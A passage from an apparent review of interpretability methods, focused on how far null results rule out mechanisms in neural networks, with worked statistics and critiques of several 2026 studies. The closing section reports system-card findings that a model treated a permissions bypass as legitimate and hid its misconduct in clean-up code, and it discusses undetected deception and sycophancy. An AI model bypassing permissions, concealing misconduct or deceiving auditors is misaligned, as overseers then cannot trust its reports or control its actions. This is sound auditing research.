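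They ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the method meant to identify it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. This would help readers see which alternatives the authors had not excluded, though it wouldn't make a circuit unique.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks perform group multiplication, a generalisation of operations such as combining two rotations. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right but not directly comparable, because their methods differed. The example shows that a credible account can be incomplete, though ordinary research did eventually resolve the conflict. Lan and colleagues call for more organised checking after publication,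 through a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, guidelines that develop from these, and a record of which claims depend on which experiments.

Some of this checking can be automated. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reruns a project's code, compares the results with the report, and tests whether the findings carry over to new models or data. The system was applied to 20 projects by AI agents and ten code repositories by human researchers. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and the system found 67 of the 87 problems that human evaluators had identified, plus 51 others. Many failures were missing packages or code that crashed, so the 90% doesn't estimate how many conclusions are false. A successful rerun wouldn't establish a mechanism either, because it relies on the same assumptions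 as the original experiment.

### Circuits with mathematical guarantees

Ordinary faithfulness tests use a finite sample of prompts, and the circuit may fail on inputs just outside it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Let f_G(z) be the network's output on an image z, and f_C(z) the circuit's output with everything outside it fixed, in their experiments at zero. The guarantee is

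‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a reference image

where δ is the largest difference they allow. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single image. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then checks the difference over the whole region. The search removes a component only if the guarantee still holds without it.

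They compared these circuits with circuits that the same search found using sampled images. The table gives the average number of units in each kind of circuit, the share of sampled-image circuits that stayed within the limit over the whole region, and the average time to find a proven circuit.

| Images | Units, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits within the limit | Units, proven circuit | Time, proven circuit |
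|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits stay within the limit by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most of them failed on some input close to the images used to select them.

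A second guarantee covers the components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues let these components take any values they could produce on a chosen region of inputs, rather than fixing them at zero, and prove that the output on each reference image still changes by at most δ. Circuits selected with zero or mean ablation met this standard in only 33% to 63% of cases. The guarantee limits the combined effect of the outside components on the output. But the circuit stays intact throughout, so the proof doesn't rule out a backup that would take over if the circuit failed.

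So far, these guarantees cover only image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks. Average circuit sizes range from 5 to 66 units, where a unit is a neuron for the digits and a convolutional filter for the other images. Hadad and colleagues report no results for language models and acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

They also show how a search can stop too early. Consider a network that combines six components by XOR, with these values for inputs x₁ and x₂:

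v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The output is always x₂, because everything except v₁ cancels. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also gives x₂, and removing any one component breaks it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. A search that tests one removal at a time would therefore keep two unnecessary components. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions under which their two guarantees together ensure that property. In the IOI circuit, however, Shi and colleagues found that faithfulness sometimes improved as they removed edges.

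A proven explanation may not be unique. In the same network, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, yet both give x₂ for every input, and neither has a component that could be removed.

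## When does a null result rule a mechanism out?

Suppose a researcher ablates every attention head in a model, one at a time, and the behaviour never changes. The finding is that no tested head shows an effect. To conclude from it that no mechanism exists, the researcher needs three more premises:

- Coverage: the tests included every component, and every combination of components, that could carry the mechanism.
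- Sensitivity: the tests would have shown an effect if there had been one.
- Form: the mechanism, if it exists, consists of the kind of unit that the tests intervened on.

Backup heads can make the first premise false, and averaging over prompts can make the second false. The third is easy to overlook because the choice of method usually settles it before the experiment starts. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as its own hypothesis. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded from the whole population after researchers excluded the neurons that responded selectively to them. A search limited to selective neurons would have missed that information.

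### Four conclusions

A null result can support one of four conclusions, depending on how many of these premises the researcher can defend.

| Conclusion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not established | The evidence neither supports the mechanism nor excludes it | Whether a model's explanation of its answer uses the cue that caused the answer |
| Inconclusive | The test was invalid, so its result counts for neither side | An ablation that zeroed the wrong numbers |
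| Bounded negative | A valid test excludes effects above a stated size, within a stated scope | An attempt to switch the operation in an arithmetic problem |
| Ruled out within a scope | A proof or an exhaustive test excludes the mechanism everywhere in the scope | A token carrying information about later tokens |

The first example is from *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026). Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence attributing a particular wrong answer to a domain expert. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. The explanations might still depend on the expert's opinion without mentioning it.

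To test this, Eftekharizadeh patched internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The patch moved the explanation's next-token scores by 0.194 when the source prompt named the original option and by 0.189 when it named a different one, so almost all of the effect was independent of which option was named. In a comparison with a neutral sentence of the same length, the part that depended on the option was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", since the cue could act through components or encodings that the experiment didn't test.

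Eftekharizadeh applies this rule to every negative result, which seems too strict for narrow claims. Another experiment erased the direction that best encoded the cue, at one token position. In the smallest model the effect was 0.0000, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue. This tightly bounds the effect of erasing that direction at that position. It is much weaker evidence about whether the explanation uses the cue, because the expert's sentence was still in the prompt, where later tokens could attend to it. The same result can therefore be a bounded negative for a narrow claim and leave a broader one not established.

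A null result is no evidence about an attention head if the code meant to ablate that head ablated something else. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code with this fault. Each attention layer of GPT-2 small joins the results of its 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and multiplies the list by an output matrix. Each block of 64 numbers belongs to one head before the multiplication, but afterwards every number can contain contributions from all 12. The code zeroed a block of 64 after the multiplication, so it never ablated an individual head. On a copying task, the scores it gave to the model's 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two sets of scores had no head in common among their top five.

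A correct ablation is also uninformative if the metric cannot change. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, however many questions he asked. But the log probability of the right answer, which averaged −7.44, could still fall.

The strongest negative conclusions sometimes follow from the architecture alone. No component at "Mary" in the IOI prompt can carry the information that "John" will be repeated, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. This holds for any weights, so it needs no experiment. Hadad and colleagues' proofs about image classifiers give similar guarantees for behaviour that depends on the weights, but only within a chosen region of inputs and while the circuit is intact.

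### Refuting a hypothesis and denying a mechanism

One failed prediction can be enough to refute a specific hypothesis. The IOI patching results refuted the hypothesis that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, but they gave no reason to doubt that the heads carry information the model uses.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a region of its motor cortex maintain a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern. This refuted the idea that the pattern depends on uninterrupted activity on that side, but the side could still help maintain it. When the researchers silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. The results suggest that either side can maintain the pattern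 and restore it in the other.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, part of an online framework for grading mechanistic claims, lists three ways to disconfirm a claim. A prediction can fail, a better method can show that the finding was an artefact, or the supposed entity can turn out to be inseparable from other processing. One example is the claim that the IOI circuit is sufficient for the task. *Verdict* counts this claim as disconfirmed because the circuit scored lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation, but it keeps the claim that the circuit's heads are necessary.

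GPT-2 small does the IOI task reliably, so something in its weights must produce the behaviour, even if this claim about the circuit is false. A sensible negative claim about a reliable behaviour therefore has to specify the kind of mechanism it rules out, such as one that uses fewer than ten heads. Refuting individual proposals establishes such a claim only if they cover every mechanism of that kind. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses about small recurrent networks and still found strong support for a mechanism.

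### How much should a null result change our minds?

Bayes' theorem shows how the answer depends on sensitivity. Let π be the prior probability that the mechanism exists, s the probability that the test detects it if it does, and f the probability of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a null result,

P(mechanism | null) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With a prior of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the results are:

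| Probability of detecting the mechanism | Probability that it exists after a null |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

For example, say a test detects a real mechanism 40% of the time and returns a null 95% of the time when the mechanism is absent. If we start with a probability of 0.5 that the mechanism is present, a null lowers it to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39. That is only a slight drop, but a null from a test that detects the mechanism 95% of the time would make it unlikely to be present.

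Repeating a weak test helps if its misses are independent. If a test detects a mechanism 40% of the time when it is present and has a 5% false positive rate, each null multiplies the odds that the mechanism is present by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Starting from a probability of 0.5, five nulls lower it to 0.09 and seven lower it to 0.04.

However, different methods often miss the same things. Suppose the mechanism, if it exists, has a 60% chance of being spread over so many components that none of the available methods can detect it. In that case, the tests behave exactly as they would if there were no mechanism. Even if the methods detect every other form perfectly, the probability can never fall below

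0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375

however many nulls accumulate. The seven failed patching tests for an authority cue, mentioned at the start, could therefore leave a probability of 0.04 or nearly ten times that, depending on whether their misses were independent. All seven used activation patching, so some shared blind spots are likely. A method that fails for different reasons would add more evidence than an eighth patching test.

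These calculations require an estimate of s. The best source is a positive control, which applies the same procedure to a case where researchers already know the mechanism is present. In Bugaud's work, a prediction rule fixed in advance found 92.0% of the true cases in 300 newly trained networks, so a miss rate of about 8% is a reasonable estimate for similar networks.

A positive control has to resemble the case of interest. Eftekharizadeh used one procedure to find 24 of 476 components that together recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. The procedure can therefore detect a large effect on the answer, but it might still miss a small effect on the explanation.

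### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of prompts, and falls as results vary more between prompts. Reporting power therefore requires specifying an effect size. If an intervention changes the answer on 30% of prompts, 32 trials are almost certain to include at least one change. If it changes the answer on 2% of prompts, the chance of seeing any change in 32 trials is 1 − 0.98³², or 48%.

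Researchers can check statistical power before interpreting a null result. Eftekharizadeh simulated power for the main tests, with a target of 0.90, and reported that one of the three models fell short at 0.86 because it had too few suitable prompts. The search for components that affect the explanation also had to pass a power gate, which tested whether the measurement could resolve the effect. The effect had to be at least twice its spread but was only 0.57 times its spread, and the best components had to recover at least twice as much as random ones but recovered only 1.85 times as much. Without the gate, a reader might have concluded that the effect was distributed widely through the model, when it may have been too small to localise.

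A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. With the ablation code corrected, Huang found that the five most important heads for copying mattered more to copying than to arithmetic, by 0.139 in log probability, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a larger repeat, the difference fell to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. Huang takes this as evidence against stable specificity. These results are a good reason not to claim specificity, but ruling it out would require evidence that any difference is too small to matter.

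### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing can show that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is at least δ and one of the hypothesis that it is at most −δ. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can conclude at that level that the effect lies between −δ and δ. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ, because each test leaves 5% on one side.

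Suppose that ablating a head changes the logit difference by 0.02 on average, and that the margin is 0.1. The conclusion depends on the standard error:

| Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.18 | Neither an effect nor its absence is established |
| 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.07 | Any effect is smaller than 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 to 0.03 | There is an effect, and it is smaller than 0.1 |

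In an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, only the third result would be significant, although the second and third both support the claim that the head has little effect.

The margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used equivalence testing to compare linear probes with more flexible ones in ten models. It set the margin at ±0.03 on a correlation scale, twice the difference it tolerated among the top three layers.

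*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), on what models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data support. Its measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. For an estimate above chance, the smallest margin at the 5% level is

estimate − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

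An estimate of 0.504 with a standard error of 0.001 would differ significantly from chance, but the formula gives a margin of 0.0056, about half a percentage point. The study has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a negligible effect can be statistically significant, and the margin is more informative than the test against chance.

Neither approach protects against an invalid test. For example, if a bug kept the intervention from changing the model, the measured effect would be exactly zero and would pass any equivalence test.

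### Zero successes in 32 trials

Quirke reports a negative result of limited scope that shows how these considerations combine. In addition to the single-step questions described earlier, Quirke gave Qwen2.5-7B problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A linear readout of the model's activations easily distinguished addition from subtraction in the inner operation. Quirke therefore added the average difference in activations between the two cases to the residual stream while the model generated its answer, and checked whether the model gave the answer for the other operation.

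The experiment had four validity gates, conditions that had to hold before the outcome counted:

- The model had to solve enough of the problems without any intervention.
- A sanity check that substituted the prompt had to pass.
- At least one strength of the intervention had to leave answers intact when the operation stayed the same.
- That strength also had to change the model's output measurably.

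The last two guard against opposite problems, an intervention that damages the model and one that does nothing.

All the gates passed, and the model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. To find what this excludes, let p be the true success rate. If the trials are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)³². A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions, leaves 2.5% on each side, so the upper limit is the rate at which zero successes would have a probability of 0.025:

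(1 − p)³² = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/32) = 0.109

Quirke had set the reference effect at 0.30 in advance, and the result excludes it by a wide margin. It doesn't exclude a success rate of 5%, at which 32 trials would produce no successes about 19% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% would require 72 trials without a success, and lowering it to 1% would require 368.

The result was the same for problems of the form (a ± b) + c. For the multiplication problems, however, the intervention clearly changed the output in only one direction and had almost no effect in the other, so the two nulls are not equally strong. Pooling them as 0 of 64 would lower the limit to 0.056, but the intervention barely did anything in half of those trials.

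A more serious gap is that Quirke had no positive control at the same site, meaning no known case in which adding a vector at that layer of Qwen switched an operation. The function vector that worked in Qwen supplied a missing task rather than replacing one that the prompt specified.

The closest control came from a two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract single digits and give only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation in a compact form in the residual stream. In that run, the same kind of intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random vector of the same length. The model didn't store the operation this way in the other two runs, so Quirke counts them as inconclusive. The method can therefore work, but it may still fail at the chosen layer of a model with 7 billion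 parameters.

Quirke also tried the experiment on a Llama model, but the test code failed before it added any vector, so that attempt is not evidence for or against the claim. Reporting it as another null result would have wrongly suggested that the result held in two models.

The bound of 0.109 applies to how often this intervention succeeds on problems like these, not to the probability that Qwen has a reusable signal for the operation. That probability depends on how likely the intervention would be to reveal such a signal, which only a suitable positive control could estimate. If the intervention had a 40% chance of revealing the signal, a null result would leave the probability that the signal exists at about 0.39, and thousands more trials of the same intervention would hardly change it.

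### The cost of testing combinations

A valid and sensitive test covers only the components it includes, and redundancy can make single components look unimportant. Testing combinations quickly becomes expensive. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form

144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs

144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344 triples

and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. With 300 prompts per set, all the pairs would take about 3 million forward passes and all the triples about 146 million. The first is feasible in a model this small. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, which form about 13 million pairs and 22 billion triples, and each pass costs far more. These counts also leave out the MLPs and treat each head as one unit across all token positions.

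Making more comparisons also requires more prompts per comparison. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of components tested, a standard correction. For a score between 0 and 1, estimating the average to within ε with error rate α takes ln(2/α)/(2ε²) prompts under a simple general bound. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, that is 738 prompts. Dividing α by 10,296, the number of pairs, raises this to 2,586 prompts per pair, so bounding every pair at once would take nearly 27 million passes. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the scores would usually need fewer.

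Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablate many random sets of heads and use a regression to estimate each head's contribution. If only k of N heads matter and their effects are additive, the number of tests needed grows roughly as k log(N/k). In their experiments, the method needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one at a time. Ablating five of the heads it found lowered performance on some tasks by up to 60%.

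This method isn't suited to ruling out redundancy, because the regression treats interactions between heads as noise. Suppose two heads can replace each other, so that performance falls by L only if both are ablated. If each test ablates every head independently with 20% probability, the best additive fit assigns each of the two heads an effect of 0.2L. The regression also shrinks small effects towards zero, so it could discard both heads.

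Grouping heads by function also reduces the number of combinations. The seven groups in the IOI circuit form only 21 pairs and 127 non-empty sets. But researchers know these groups only because they have already found the circuit, so the groups leave out any head they missed.

Bottlenecks are more useful when the circuit is unknown. Whatever the 60 heads and 5 MLPs in the first five layers write at one token position reaches the later layers through the residual stream at that position. Replacing the whole stream there tests all these contributions at once. The test doesn't cover information that other positions read from this position before the replacement, or copies held elsewhere.

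A null result for a large set of components doesn't by itself rule out an effect from a smaller set inside it, because opposing contributions can cancel. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit did more damage than ablating all 144 attention heads. To rule out every subset with one test, researchers would need to argue that ablating more components can never undo the damage from ablating fewer.

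Proofs can replace some of these tests. Hadad and colleagues link circuits to blocking subgraphs, which are sets that share at least one component with every circuit that can do the task. Studying such a set is enough to know where any mechanism must pass. In the XOR network described above, {v₁, v₂, v₃} is such a set. The remaining components carry only x₁ XOR x₂ or 0, so no combination of them can produce x₂. This rules out every combination without testing each one separately.

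### Reporting a negative result

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires every verdict to state the component, the behaviour, the model and task, the strength of the evidence, and the type of claim. Strength ranges from "proposed" to "validated", with two separate labels, "underdetermined" for evidence that fits several mechanisms and "disconfirmed" for a claim that has failed decisively. A partial verdict must also list the kinds of validity that remain unaddressed, which makes it harder for later papers to overstate the result.

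This scheme works better for claims that a component does something than for claims that no component does. It has no label for a bounded negative or an invalid test. A negative verdict also needs to state the largest effect the data allow and give evidence that the test could have detected a larger one. For Quirke's experiment, it might read: "Adding the tested direction at the tested layer of Qwen2.5-7B switches the inner operation in at most 10.9% of such problems (95% interval). This result does not address other components, other models, or the test's sensitivity at this layer."

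In Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, the researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then calculates an interval for the average score. Unlike an ordinary interval, this one stays valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. In GPT-2 small, 110 samples were enough to certify that restoring three heads recovers at least 90% of IOI performance. To support a negative claim, a researcher would instead keep sampling until the interval's upper limit fell below the smallest effect that matters.

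However, "not certified" can mean either that the data rule out the required agreement (a bounded negative) or that the estimate is too imprecise to establish it. In one experiment, Asiaee tested 12 compressed versions of an image classifier, and none reached the required agreement of 0.90 with the original. The best estimate was 0.689, with a margin of 0.046, so the data clearly excluded 0.90. In an easier setting, imprecision was the only obstacle. One version had an estimated agreement of 0.929 but remained uncertified after 10,000 samples under the simple bound, while a tighter bound certified it after 1,813.

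Asiaee also limits patching scores to the range from 0 to 1. A patch that makes performance worse, such as restoring negative name mover 10.7, would score 0, the same as a patch with no effect. A claim of no effect requires a score that can go below zero. More generally, Asiaee acknowledges that the method reliably estimates the chosen quantity but cannot show that it is the right quantity for the claim.

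In Bugaud's Predict–Intervene–Validate procedure, researchers register a prediction and its threshold before generating the test data, intervene with controls and at several strengths, and then test whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings. Bugaud provides sample sizes for each stage. Registration matters for negative results because a researcher who can choose the threshold afterwards can report a weak effect as either a success or a null. Bugaud's demonstration used hundreds of trained copies of a simple kind of recurrent network, and that many copies would be hard to obtain for a large language model.

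A study that tests many hypotheses should count negative, inconclusive and positive results separately. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data and classed about 70 as decisively negative, 30 as inconclusive and 40 as at least weakly positive. About 27 of the 40 passed their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one. The 25 or more that failed only at these later stages should be counted as "not established" rather than added to the 70 negatives, because failing a control leaves a hypothesis unsupported but doesn't show that it is false.

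## How strong are published negative findings?

Three studies from 2026 report negative results in enough detail for readers to tell what each one rules out. The first ablates attention heads. The other two study how models answer questions rather than how their components work, but they are useful examples of how to report a null result.

### Heads that seem to encode gene regulation

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Its input is a list of one cell's genes, ranked by activity, so each attention weight links one gene to another. Some biologists have used these weights as evidence that one gene regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested that practice on a version of the model with 18 layers of 18 heads.

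Biologists suppressed one gene at a time in a human cell line and recorded which other genes changed. For each of 280 suppressed genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by attention weight and used the AUROC to measure how well the ranking picked out the genes that changed. Ranking by attention in layer 13 scored 0.704, and ranking by the correlation between two genes' activity scored 0.703, where chance is 0.5. On a set of 151 suppressed genes, ranking genes by how much their activity varies, regardless of which gene was suppressed, scored 0.881.

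Kendiukhov draws two negative conclusions, and the evidence for them differs a lot in strength. One is that attention adds nothing to simple facts about each gene. A classifier that used only a gene's average activity, its variance and how often it went undetected reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.000. Kendiukhov says 559,720 gene pairs give more than 99% power to detect an improvement of 0.005. Pairs that share a suppressed gene are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than that, but the interval still excludes an improvement of that size. In a second cell line, with 1,167 suppressed genes, adding attention changed the score by 0.0001.

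This is a good bounded negative result about attention weights as an extra input to these classifiers. "Zero value" slightly overstates it, since the largest gain under harder tests was 0.009 on a precision-based measure, a relative improvement of less than 4%.

The other conclusion is causal. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention weights recover known regulatory pairs from a reference database, then disabled the highest-ranked ones and recomputed the AUROC:

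| Intervention | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Mask the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 "regulatory" heads | 0.704, 0.704, 0.703, 0.701 |
| Mask 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Mask all 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| Make attention uniform in the top 5 or 10 heads | 0.704, 0.703 |
| Remove the MLP output in layer 15, or in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| Remove the MLP output in layer 8 | About 0.699 |

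Kendiukhov considers it "unlikely that concentrated regulatory signal exists in any head subset" because masking heads, making attention uniform and removing MLPs all gave null results. But all three methods could give null results if heads and MLPs can replace each other, since none of the conditions blocks both together. Masking some heads leaves the other heads and all the MLPs in place, while removing MLPs leaves every head. Uniform attention stops a head from weighting some positions more than others, but the head still passes on an average of the information at those positions.

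Kendiukhov calls the pattern "distributed redundancy", which fits that possibility. That label does not fit the paper's other statement, that the regulatory heads make no causal contribution, because redundant heads may well carry the signal. Kendiukhov also warns in the supplement against assuming that effects add up. In archived mediation data from three tissues, the effects of individual components did not sum to the total effect in 10 of 16 comparisons.

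The experiments also cover few of the possible subsets of heads. The 324 heads form about 29 billion sets of five, and Kendiukhov tested 13 head-masking conditions. One of these, masking 20 random heads, lowered the score by 0.007. That is only about 3% of the score's margin above chance, but it means the score depends on some heads.

### Could the ablations have changed the score?

A more basic problem is that Kendiukhov seems to have computed the ablation scores from layer 13's attention weights, not from the model's output. Kendiukhov's summary of the analyses lists attention weights as the source of the scores, and the baseline of 0.704 is the same as the score for layer 13. If so, nothing that happens after layer 13 computes its attention could affect the scores.

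That would explain most of the table. The heads in layer 14 and the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 all act too late to matter, and removing them left the score exactly at baseline. The MLP in layer 8 acts early enough, and removing it lowered the score. The signal that Kendiukhov used to rank the heads is strongest in the late layers, so many of the "regulatory" heads probably act too late as well. A random set would include many early heads.

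Kendiukhov checked whether six of the interventions worked. All six changed the model's internal activations, and masking the regulatory heads changed the output logits 23 times as much as masking random heads. But a change in the logits doesn't show that the intervention could affect a score taken from layer 13. If this reading is right, several of the null results are inconclusive, as they would be with a faulty ablation, because they would have been the same whatever those heads do. Repeating the experiment with a score taken from the model's final output would settle this.

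Kendiukhov acknowledges that the paper has no decisive positive control, so the negative results could reflect limits of the test rather than of the model. He points to indirect evidence that the test is sensitive, such as scores for gene pairs beating chance for 7 of 18 regulatory genes. A more direct check would add an artificial score containing a known amount of information about each pair, and find the smallest amount that improves the classifier. This would calibrate the claim about added value, but not the claim about heads.

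Kendiukhov also lists the null ablation result among conclusions that "remain significant" after correction for multiple tests. Such a correction makes effects harder to detect, so still finding no effect afterward does not strengthen the null result.

### A tight bound on what models report

Many oversight proposals rely on the assumption that a model can describe its own computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tests a simple version of that ability. The experimenter gives a model a question from an ordinary benchmark, alters its activations while it runs, and asks whether anything changed. In a matched sham run, the experimenter asks the same questions but leaves the activations unaltered. A model that always answers "yes" is right in every altered run and wrong in every sham run, so it scores at chance.

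Across 11,216 matched pairs, the models' answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007. The paper also reports an equivalence test, which rules out an advantage over chance greater than 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, but not one of 0.10 points.

Two checks make this null result more informative than most. As a positive control, the experimenter fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to report this kind of alteration and tested it on alterations not seen in training. It answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, which shows that the procedure can register a successful report. Second, a linear probe on the activations of the two models with the most data distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and made no errors in the later layers tested. The activations therefore contained the information,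 although the models did not report it.

The paper's headline claim is that none of eight models can do this, but the tight bound supports only part of that claim because all 11,216 pairs behind it come from Qwen and Mistral, with alterations at one layer. A separate test covers all eight models but has only 508 pairs, and some models contribute very little to it. The smallest model rarely gave a scorable answer, and another lost two thirds of its altered runs because its reasoning exceeded the length limit, so the result is inconclusive for those two models.

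Even for Qwen and Mistral, the equivalence bound depends on how the experimenter treats unreadable answers. The main analysis drops any pair that contains one. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change moves d′, a standard measure of how well two conditions can be told apart, from +0.004 to −0.122, probably because alterations made such answers more common. The bound therefore applies only to pairs with two readable answers.

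The result also depends on the form of the answer. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, and a constant answer gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 with no variation from trial to trial. The interval is narrow partly because Qwen's answers varied so little. However, Qwen's stated confidence distinguished altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The paper therefore bounds the information in the models' yes-or-no answers but does not show that none reaches their output.

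### One confirmed null and several unresolved ones

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up its answer when a user objects. The benchmark SycEval measures it with scripted objections, each of which includes an instruction to reply concisely. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested whether the place of such instructions affects the measurement. They also tested whether it matters if the objection names an alternative answer. Several of their comparisons found no significant effect, and they reported equivalence tests for these instead of treating them all as nulls:

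| Comparison | Change (percentage points) | Bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the instruction into the question: Qwen3-4B, free-form answers | +0.7 | ±4.5 | Confirmed null |
| Move the instruction into the question: Qwen3-4B with compressed weights, multiple choice | −7.8 | ±15.2 | Unresolved |
| Name an answer in an objection that already gives a made-up reason: Llama-3.1-8B | +5.9 | ±11.4 | Inconclusive |
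| Name an answer in an objection that also cites a fake source: Llama-3.1-8B | +4.3 | ±9.0 | Leans towards no effect |

The second row shows why a non-significant result is not proof of no effect. According to the text, the change of −7.8 points was not significant (p = 0.10), although one table gives p = 0.017 for the same comparison. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with uncompressed weights, the change was −11.1 points (p = 0.046). The evidence for an effect is still weak.

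Their bounds are less convincing when based on sample size. They say the ±15.2 bound is wider because fewer questions were available, but the smallest effect that would matter doesn't grow when the sample shrinks. The ±4.5 bound is better because they set it before running the test. It also excludes an effect as large as the 5.1-point reduction in sycophancy they found when moving the same instruction in Llama.

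The confirmed null is based on 196 questions with 20 sampled answers each. It narrowly passes the equivalence test (p = 0.0415), and a Bayes factor of about 12 also favours no effect. However, its scope is narrow. When the objection named an answer, moving the instruction lowered Qwen's rate by 4.8 points, a change that was not significant but does not count as a null either.

Opposite changes may also cancel out in the average. Qwen gave way slightly more often overall, but on questions it had first answered correctly, the rate fell from 32.8% to 28.8%, so it presumably rose on the others. Qwen's replies also hit the length limit at different rates in the two conditions (21% and 38%), and a cut-off reply counts as not giving way. Gupta and colleagues found that this barely affected their comparison between Qwen and Llama, but it could still hide a small effect in Qwen alone.

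### When an audit finds nothing

In all three studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. A developer auditing a model before release may want to claim much more, for example that the model contains no deceptive or hidden mechanism. No list of components and behaviours covers everything that claim rules out. The mechanism might respond only to prompts that nobody tried, or take a form that the audit's tools cannot detect.

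When a report gives no successes in 32 trials, readers can use the number of trials to calculate which success rates the result excludes. They can't do this for "We found no deception" unless the auditors state what they searched for, on which prompts and with which tools. Even then, the result covers only that search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that deceptive behaviours may remain undetected as models grow, and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

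Developers publish results from such audits in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reports that Anthropic often audits models with tools that read their activations. It gives as examples the claims in recent system cards that the model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" and that the model was aware that its clean-up code hid its misconduct.

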